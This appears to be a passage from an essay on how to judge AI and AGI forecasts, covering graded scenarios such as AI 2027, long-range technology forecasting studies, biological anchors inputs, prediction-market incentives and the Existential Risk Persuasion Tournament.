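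Kokotajlo gave the grading little weight in his own forecast. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and he moved his date only one month earlier in response. The scenario was never Lifland's median forecast. When the project's earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, his median was 2030. If 2027 passes without a takeoff, that will be much stronger evidence against the scenario than against Lifland's forecasting.

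### Grades from authors and from outsiders

Authors who grade their own predictions know what they meant, but they also have a reason to be generous. Outsiders don't seem to have graded *AI 2027* more harshly than its authors did. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put progress "roughly one month behind the scenario" in the autumn of 2025. After about six months, that is roughly 83% of the scenario's pace, close to the authors' median for individual predictions.

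*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) splits the scenario into 53 predictions. It lists 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. It reports that 27 of the 53, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. This percentage depends heavily on which predictions are counted, so any one figure is of little use alone. Leaving out the nine untestable predictions raises it to 61%, and leaving out the "emerging" ones as well raises it to 87%. Counting only the confirmed predictions, out of all 53, lowers it to 26%.

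The views of people who had disagreed with the scenario are more persuasive. Forecasters from FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, studied the scenario's models before publication and concluded that AI would take longer to surpass human coders. A year later, one of them wrote that many specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. He had argued against the forecast and had no reason to flatter it, although he was giving an overall impression rather than a count of correct predictions.

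An outside grader can also be hasty or less than fully independent. The person who graded Kokotajlo's 2021 essay spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. Lifland hadn't reviewed every claim and didn't endorse all the scores. The grader also had o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, score the predictions without web access. On a scale from 0 to 2, its scores differed from the human's by 0.75 on average, and it graded a prediction about 2030 as if the date had passed. Newer models would surely do better, but readers would still need to see the evidence behind each grade. Publishing all the claims and verdicts, as this grader did, matters more than who does the grading, because anyone can then find an error in the totals or dispute a verdict.

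### Lists of predictions

Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The score is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits get half credit. Partial hits matter more in the latest round, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The score for that round ranges from 20% to 70%, depending on how much credit partial hits get.

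The authors gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Getting 33 full hits out of 69 is about what they should have expected if they were around 50% sure of each prediction, but if they were 90% sure, they were badly overconfident. Readers also can't tell from the hit rate alone how much skill it took. The authors say that most of their predictions were about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. If such events happen 20% of the time, guessing would produce about 14 hits and 33 would be excellent, but 33 would be unremarkable if they happen half the time.

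The list is more useful for showing where its authors go wrong. In an analysis of the earlier rounds, they scored 75% on what AI companies would do but 38% on both investment and geopolitics, which had only four predictions each. Many of their misses were early rather than mistaken. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. They would get some credit for this under a "pace of progress" measure, but they get none when hits are counted yearly.

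Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made ten predictions for 2026 in January and graded them in August in the Planned Obsolescence post *Hurtling through 2026*. Readers can score her because she gave five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. If four of the first five and one of the second five come true by the end of the year, her average Brier score will be 0.16, which is what a calibrated forecaster would expect. Readers can also calculate that a single disputed grade matters a lot. Counting the ambiguous mathematics paper as a Yes instead of a No would worsen her average by 0.06 ((0.64 − 0.04) / 10).

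By August one of the 80% predictions, that AI would play a game like *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old, seemed to have come true. Anthropic's model Fable had finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. A 20% prediction, that AI would match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2*, had not come true. Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected.

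Ten questions are too few to establish skill. She had been too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025, but in early 2026, ten months before her new software engineering forecasts were due, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that they already felt "much too conservative." Lowering those forecasts to correct for her optimism the year before would have made them worse.

Her January post also gave a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 and a 5% chance of AI that beats top human experts, according to a summary posted under Planned Obsolescence. If neither happens, her Brier score on these forecasts will be almost the same as that of someone who gave each a 1% chance. These forecasts matter most for AGI, but a single year can test them only if one of the events happens.

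Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, sorted its major predictions into three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade. That is the only settled verdict of the eight, because "on track" means that a prediction could still come true. The scorecard therefore helps readers follow the argument but doesn't give them a meaningful hit rate. Edison does say what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the standards later. Edison also discloses that AI probably wrote more than 30% of the text, which is a reason to check the evidence but doesn't make the grades wrong.

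In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor (2025) graded twelve predictions about 2025, each from a different person. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false or probably false. Nine of those ten expected too much of AI, while the tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated how well language models would handle a word puzzle. The correct prediction came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no single system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks.

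Only one of the twelve people gave a probability, 60% for an AI model solving a Millennium Prize Problem. One prediction per person is too few to show who is a good forecaster. Taylor also had to interpret some of the predictions. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Grading this literally would have required counting lines of code, but Taylor thinks that is the wrong measure, and she marked the prediction false "in the relevant sense".

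### Skill, luck and selection

Kokotajlo's 54% understates his skill in one way, because a detailed story contains so many claims that almost nobody could get them all right. If each of 35 independent claims had a 70% chance of being right, the chance of a perfect score would be about 1 in 260,000. Someone could easily beat 54% by predicting only that next year will resemble this one. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), he challenged critics to produce their own story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That would be a fair comparison, but it is possible only if other people wrote such stories.

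Without such a rival, the result depends on how likely informed people in 2021 would have considered his claims. The following calculation assumes he would have given each claim a 50% chance, and it leaves out the nine partial hits. If informed people would have given each claim 20%, each hit favours him by 2.5 to 1, and the 19 hits and 7 misses together favour him by more than a million to one. If they would have said 40%, the combined odds are only about 19 to 1. If they would also have said 50%, the record doesn't favour him at all. The grader tried to fill this gap with difficulty ratings, but they can't replace probabilities written down in 2021.

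Even the 19 to 1 figure is too high, because the claims are far from independent. Many of the hits follow from one very good idea of Kokotajlo's, that companies would turn text predictors into chatbots and then into agents. If the claims had an average correlation of 0.1, the 35 would carry about as much information as eight independent ones.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is also well known partly because it did well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* opened with the essay and declared "He got it all right", before listing several things he had got wrong. A success picked out afterwards is weaker evidence than it looks. If 100 people had written such stories and each had a 2% chance of doing this well, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. With ten writers, the chance would be only 18%. Kokotajlo wrote his essay for a workshop on such stories and hoped it would encourage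 others to write more, so the number of serious rivals was probably closer to ten than to 100. Grading every story from that workshop would be a better test than grading his again.

Predictions that resolved after he became known for the essay avoid this problem. In AI Digest's survey about 2025, he finished 41st of 413 (roughly the top 10%), and the AI Futures Project reports that he was 8th of the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 (roughly the top 6%). Nobody who praised the essay in April 2025 could have known this result. It suggests that he is good at forecasting AI over a year or so, though not as far ahead of everyone else as the essay's reputation implies.

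Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should raise her trust in *AI 2027*, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that the newer scenario extends fewer years ahead but includes more technological changes. People may accept its beginning but reject its ending. Matthew Barnett, in a prediction that Taylor collected, expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around 2029 but doesn't expect economic growth above 15% in any year up to then. If the early chapters keep coming true, that will support Barnett's view as well as Kokotajlo's.

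## Why long-range technology forecasts are hard to evaluate

The scenarios and lists that people have graded so far mostly looked one to five years ahead, but the median expert on the LEAP panel puts AGI in 2050. One way to judge a forecast like that is to check how old forecasts with similar lead times turned out. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried this for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker whose staff make forecasts ten or more years ahead. He found it difficult to learn much from the old forecasts, for seven reasons.

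### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet has grown since the late 1960s, so graders could pick different decades for when this came true, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but graders could disagree about whether that counts. Naming a judge in advance would help, but after 36 years the judge may have died or lost interest.

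Some forecasters were precise. One predicted in 1972 that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong as written, although carbon dioxide rose by about four-fifths of the predicted amount.

Even a precise forecast is hard to check if nobody collected the right data. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers found two sources for the true number, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the sources had figures only for other years. Forecasts about AI will probably be harder to check after 20 years, because AI benchmarks change much faster than population statistics.

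Old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities. At most, the forecasters wrote "possibly" or "likely", which different readers take to mean very different things.

Without a baseline, nobody can tell how hard a forecast was. In his early work, Tetlock asked questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so he knew a random guess would be right a third of the time. The 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 has no such baseline.

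The forecasters had little reason to try hard, because most had no plan to check the results. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who wrote and funded the most prominent long-range studies never went back to grade them.

When one method's forecasts were better than another's, the studies usually couldn't show why. Researchers hadn't assigned people to methods at random, so better forecasters might have preferred the method that did better.

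Finally, the accuracy of old forecasts may not be a good guide to the accuracy of new ones. Many forecasters now practise giving calibrated probabilities and start from base rates, which should make them more accurate than forecasters were in 1964. But Muehlhauser says his colleagues often write their forecasts quickly and too imprecisely to grade, and many are about things with no base rate. Forecasts of AGI also have no base rate to start from.

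### Studies that counted hits

Several researchers have graded old forecasts anyway. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one. They gave a 1 to remarkable predictions that had come true, a 2 to good ones that had come true, a 3 to those that hadn't happened yet, and a 4 or 5 to mistakes. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best rated, and human hibernation for months or years was among the worst.

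This rule is stricter than it looks. If seven experts rated a forecast 2 and the eighth rated it 3, the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would count as inaccurate, even though seven of the eight thought it had come true. If one of the seven had given it a 1 instead, the forecast would have passed.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They described a second list, of less likely innovations, as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser therefore infers that they were more than 83% sure of everything on the first list. If they were 90% sure of each item and 45% came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than if they had said 50% every time. But they also wrote in their book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future,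 so they might have rejected this reading.

Fye and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted year. An event predicted in 1990 for 2010, for example, could come up to six years early or late. By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts with lead times of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. The rule treats an event that arrived much too early the same as one that never happened, so this drop is weaker evidence than it seems that accuracy collapses after a decade.

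Muehlhauser commissioned the same researchers to do a second study, Mullins (2018), which covered only long-range forecasts. They registered their plan in advance and published their data, but they treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. This doesn't suit some forecasts, such as a 1983 forecast that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a significant number of farms by 2000. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, although he thinks someone could usefully regrade its forecasts.

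Kott and Perconti (2018) report the most favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, where they judge the overall accuracy of the forecasts they studied to be "quite high". They collected 81 forecasts about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields, giving partial credit to those that were partly right. A forecast counted as entirely true if any developed country had a tested system, a product on sale or even an experimental version in use.

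That standard is generous, because the technology didn't have to be widely adopted. But the researchers also removed qualifications, turning "X is possible if research on Z succeeds" into "X will be available", which made some forecasts harder to fulfil than the forecasters intended. Graders could also disagree completely. Six gave full marks to the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, while one gave 0.7 and one gave zero. The researchers settled such disagreements by choosing the prevailing view, giving special weight to the graders who knew the field best.

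Hit rates from these studies aren't comparable, because the same forecast can pass one test and fail another. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would be available in 2020, and it went on sale in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, while Fye and colleagues would call it a failure because the weapon came 15 years early.

Accuracy varied by field under two different scoring rules. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Kott and Perconti also found large differences in accuracy between information technologies and those meant to have physical effects. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts about AI, but the successful computing forecasts of 1967 were mostly about wider use of machines that already existed, and AGI doesn't exist yet.

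### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, thought people were too pessimistic about long-range forecasting. As Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, explains, he had a company called Arb Research grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were science fiction writers, famous for their stories rather than for being right about the future, so choosing them avoided picking people because of their hits. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and found these predictions with lead times of 30 years or more:

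| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, leaving out ambiguous | Share right among "difficult" predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky judged Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. He points out that the novelists were making casual remarks, while some researchers have spent thousands of hours on forecasts of advanced AI. He argues that even if the AI forecasts are no better than Asimov's, a roughly 50% chance of being right is enough to take them seriously.

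He also agrees that many old forecasters were overconfident, but not that they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. Kahn and Wiener's 45% looks respectable if we set aside how confident they said they were.

Karnofsky's critics dispute both the grading and the choice of people. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner." A commenter on LessWrong's copy of Karnofsky's post pointed out that Arb marked this wrong, though a person orbited the Earth 12 years later. The grader may have thought Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people. Another critic instead graded people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged their record quite bad overall.

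The difficulty ratings have the same weakness as those for Kokotajlo's essay, because the graders already knew the outcomes. It's hard to call a prediction "prescient", the top rating, after learning that it was wrong. This may be why Asimov and Clarke appear to have done better on difficult predictions than on the rest. Clarke's result could also be luck, since only 24 of his difficult predictions had a clear outcome.

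Most of these predictions had no date, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in AGI, because people who disagree about AGI mostly disagree about when it will arrive. Arb estimated the missing dates from the average lead time of the same author's dated predictions. The results therefore give some evidence about whether the three writers could foresee what would be invented, but little about whether they could foresee when.

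Ray Kurzweil's predictions are a better test of timing because he gave dates. In 1999 he made predictions about both 2009 and 2019. According to Karnofsky, about as many of the 2009 predictions were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false, but for 2019 the false predictions outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil made both sets in the same year, so a difference in skill can't explain the drop, but he may have made bolder claims about 2019.

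### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock has the best data on how forecasting accuracy changes over 25 years. While gathering forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment*, he also asked some people about the more distant future, and the last of their 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

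In 1988, 13 people estimated the probability that each of 21 countries and groups would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list, and also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. Of these 47 people, 15 were specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group were specialists in borders. The others served as well-educated generalists.

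The researchers compared their Brier scores with those of two simple rules. One always predicted no change, and the other always gave the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecast | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| True base rate | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
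| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

All the scores get worse with time, but this doesn't prove that the forecasters lost skill. More countries change in 25 years than in five, which makes the outcomes harder to guess even for someone who knows the base rate. The nuclear specialists had about half the error of the base-rate rule at 25 years. On borders, the forecasters' error was a third smaller than the rule's at five years but only about an eighth smaller at 25, so their advantage did shrink.

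In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured discrimination directly by calculating how often forecasts gave a higher probability to a case that happened than to one that didn't. For nuclear specialists, this fell only from 98% for five-year forecasts to 97% for 25-year forecasts, and for generalists it fell from 93% to 89%. For forecasts about borders, it fell from 86% to 75% for both groups.

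The nuclear specialists' five-year and 25-year forecasts were also more consistent with each other. Someone who sees a 10% risk over five years, and expects the same risk in each later five-year period, should give 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% for 25 years. People who gave 10% or more for five years usually gave less for 25 years than this calculation implies, and the nuclear specialists came closest to it.

Expertise may have helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons because building them is a technical problem. Poast suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that even well-informed readers of the news miss important details and overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. Border disputes require less technical knowledge and have more varied causes. Another commentator, Treisman, argued that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that aren't obvious to everyone.

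Building AGI is a technical problem, like building nuclear weapons, and outsiders can watch companies buy chips much as nuclear specialists watch weapons programmes. But by 1988 several countries had already built nuclear weapons, so the specialists had examples to learn from, whereas AGI forecasters have none.

The forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends on three countries. The specialists gave Iran an average 52% chance of becoming one, and either outcome was plausible. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if Iran, Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia had all acquired nuclear weapons, and the specialists kept most of their advantage. In their later reply, however, the researchers wrote that such a chain reaction would make the advantage "vanish fast".

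Researchers who tested 25-year forecasts chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Fewer than a quarter of the cases changed in that time, so a forecaster who expected everything to stay the same would usually be right. AI changes much faster. In AI Digest's survey, assuming no change would have produced large errors on most of the benchmarks after a single year. The 25-year results disprove the claim that long-range forecasting is always impossible, but they are weak evidence that anyone can do it for a fast-changing technology.

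### Checking the inputs of biological anchors

People don't always have to wait for a long-range forecast to come due. If it comes from a model, they can check the numbers that went into the model. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, when human-level AI would arrive. *Biological Anchors*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the report she wrote. Her method had three steps:

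1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI. Cotra averaged several guesses based on biology, such as the computing capacity of a human brain and all the computation done by animal brains during evolution.
2. Estimate how fast the available computation would grow, from companies' spending, the price of hardware, and algorithmic progress, which lets an AI reach the same ability with less computation.
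3. Find the date when the available computation would reach the required amount.

The result was a forecast centred on the 2050s. Alexander revisited it in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's 2025 check of Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Crox took the real figures from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used for training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
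| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both combined | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is the combined figure divided by algorithmic progress.) Cotra and Davidson were close on both spending and hardware prices, which Alexander considers impressive because it meant predicting the boom in giant data centres. They did not account for companies also lengthening their training runs. Their estimate of algorithmic progress was far off and accounts for about three-quarters of the total error, measured on a logarithmic scale.

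Small differences in yearly growth become large over time. If AGI needed a trillion times more effective computation than the models of 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years if effective computation multiplied by 3.6 each year, but about 12 years if it multiplied by 10.7.

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had grown about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for AGI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. Later research suggested that image recognition instead understated progress, because it was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the big improvements. Even without her adjustment, her estimate would have been 1.7, well below 3.0.

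Cotra warned in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and expected many readers to want to change her assumptions. By 2022 she had moved her own forecast to 2040, according to Alexander. Despite her warning, the report's forecast was too narrow, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecasts of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had criticized the model for using single values for uncertain inputs such as algorithmic progress, where a range would have made early dates look more likely.

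Checking the inputs also helps us judge the report's critics. Yudkowsky argued that AGI would come sooner than Cotra's model predicted, partly because researchers would discover a new approach to AI. Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, but that the new approach hasn't appeared and the existing one has improved faster instead. Someone who looked only at the dates would give Yudkowsky's reasoning too much credit.

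When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it predicted AGI in 2030. The forecast remains untested because nobody can check how much computation AGI needs until someone builds it. Alexander says Cotra's estimate of this requirement fits how far AI seems to have come, but this is only an impression. Faster growth in computation makes errors in this estimate matter less. If AGI needs 1,000 times more computation than Cotra thought, that adds about five years if computation grows 3.6 times a year, but only about three if it grows 10.7 times a year, provided that growth doesn't slow down.

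### Rewards that arrive decades later

Cotra could learn from her mistake within a few years, but most long-range forecasters get no such feedback, and they have little to gain by being right. Kahn died in 1983, 17 years before the target date of his forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues' forecasters spent about a minute on each country and were anonymous, so their accuracy could not affect their reputations.

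Prediction markets offer money, but a trader who bets on AGI by 2046 may have to leave the stake there for 20 years. Suppose a share that pays $1 if AGI arrives by the deadline costs p, a share that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 1 − p, and savings would grow by 4% a year. One trader thinks the probability is q and another thinks it is r. Over T years, the first does better by buying than by saving only if q > 1.04ᵀ × p. The second does better only if 1 − r > 1.04ᵀ × (1 − p). Adding these together gives

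q − r > 1.04ᵀ − 1.

| Years until the deadline | How far apart the two traders must be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 percentage points |
| 5 | 22 points |
| 10 | 48 points |
| 18 or more | Over 100 points, which is impossible |

If a prediction market pays no interest on stakes, two traders who plan to hold their shares until an 18-year deadline won't bet against each other, even if one is certain that AGI will arrive by then and the other is certain that it won't. They may still trade if they hope to sell sooner, but then the market rewards them for predicting the price rather than whether AGI will arrive. A market can solve this by paying interest on the stakes.

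Paying interest on long-term bets doesn't help when the bet is on catastrophe, because if AI kills everyone, the person who predicted it can't collect. Scoring forecasts has the same weakness. In 1997 Tetlock's nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. The specialists would have scored worse if a war had come, but a large enough war would have left nobody to calculate the scores.

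The pessimist therefore has to receive the money first. For example, a sceptic pays a pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist pays back $200 in ten years if humanity is still alive. The $100 would grow to $148 in savings over that time, so the deal is worthwhile for the pessimist if the chance of extinction is above 26% (1 − 148/200). A sceptic who thinks the chance is close to zero also expects to profit, but has to trust someone who sees little reason to save for the repayment.

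This bet is effectively a loan at about 7.2% interest, so whether someone takes it is poor evidence of what they believe about AI. Even people who expect AI to kill everyone would do better with a bank loan if they can get a lower rate, while people who can't might accept the sceptic's offer without worrying about AI.

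## Whether short-range accuracy supports forecasts of AGI

Suppose a superforecaster with an excellent record on elections and wars says that AGI won't arrive before 2045. Anyone who believes the forecast because of that record is making two inferences.

Using a forecaster's short-range record on political questions to support their forecast of AGI requires two inferences. The first, from politics to AI, assumes that accuracy comes mainly from general habits, such as starting from base rates and changing one's mind in small steps, and that these habits work as well for AI as for elections. The second, from short lead times to long ones, assumes that people who understand what will happen next year also understand what will decide the date of AGI. If the forecaster is an AI researcher with a good record of predicting benchmark results, only the second inference is needed.

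Good short-range forecasters can be wrong about AGI for either of two separate reasons. Revising forecasts in small steps is sensible when most news is noise, but too slow in a field that changes within months. Someone could also forecast benchmark results perfectly every year and still be wrong about AGI because they misjudge how much of human work the benchmarks cover. The nuclear specialists studied by Tetlock and colleagues kept nearly all their forecasting skill over 25 years, but on a subject where little changed.

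### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best test of both inferences so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, then debated with the other group and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

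By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
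| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. If the four results were independent, Bayes' rule would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But language models improved faster than expected, which helps explain all four. If the four results amount to a single surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

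Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The experts' higher expectations of technology made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50.

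Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Someone who always predicted no change would also have said every year that AGI wasn't coming, so a good score on these questions may reflect a habit that fails when something new arrives.

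Forecasts were also too low in earlier contests on AI benchmarks run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters from the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and that they still underestimated it in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that experts did worse than the forecasters. Both report that the forecasters' predictions were too low both times, so that finding is firmer than any ranking of superforecasters against experts.

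### Accuracy and beliefs about the long run

The organisers also wanted to know whether people who are accurate about the near future hold different views about the distant future. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-range risks were all close to zero, so accuracy on those questions gave readers no reason to favour either side.

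This is weaker evidence against using short-range records than it sounds. Luck has a large effect on scores from 38 questions, which makes real relationships harder to detect. If skill explained 30% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.16 (0.3 × √0.3), and a study with 169 people could easily miss it. The long-range estimates were also about catastrophes rather than dates for AGI.

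One unresolved question from the tournament is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. Otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91), which is hardly any evidence about which group forecasts better.

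The participants disagreed much less about the next few years than about the rest of the century. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that people who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The researchers suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when their forecasts would not soon be checked. That may be right, but someone who expects the danger to start only when AI surpasses humans would also have made ordinary forecasts about 2024.

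*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* helps show where the two groups disagree. It puts their forecasts about the drivers of AI progress into an Epoch AI model that estimates the arrival date of transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model, using the group's own inputs | 35% | 46% |
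| The group's direct answer | 3.8% | 16% |

The model's answers differ by a factor of 1.3, but the direct answers differ by a factor of more than four. The inputs therefore seem to explain only a small part of the gap between the direct answers, although they didn't exactly match what the model needed. Both groups would probably also reject the model's assumptions about how such inputs lead to transformative AI. Forecasters can build a record on the inputs within a few years, but that record won't settle whether the assumptions are right.

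### Whether to trust superforecasters on AGI

Superforecasters are still worth listening to. They matched the experts overall, even though the questions were in the experts' own fields. The experts were also an unusual group. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cites the study's figure that 42% of experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been those most inclined to take extreme risks seriously.

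Superforecasters also change their minds. In 2022, their median date for AGI was 2081. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047. The two forecasts used different definitions and conditions, and some of the forecasters were different, but it would be odd to reject the later forecast because of the earlier one.

The case against superforecasters is that their known errors about AI mostly run in the same direction, plausibly because they earned their title by forecasting politics. Expecting little change is a good starting point in politics, but for AGI it comes close to assuming the answer. One commenter also notes that Metaculus and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, did very well in Astral Codex Ten's contests two years running, and that both give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter concedes that this is a tiny sample and that they may have noticed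 it because they agree with the higher estimates.

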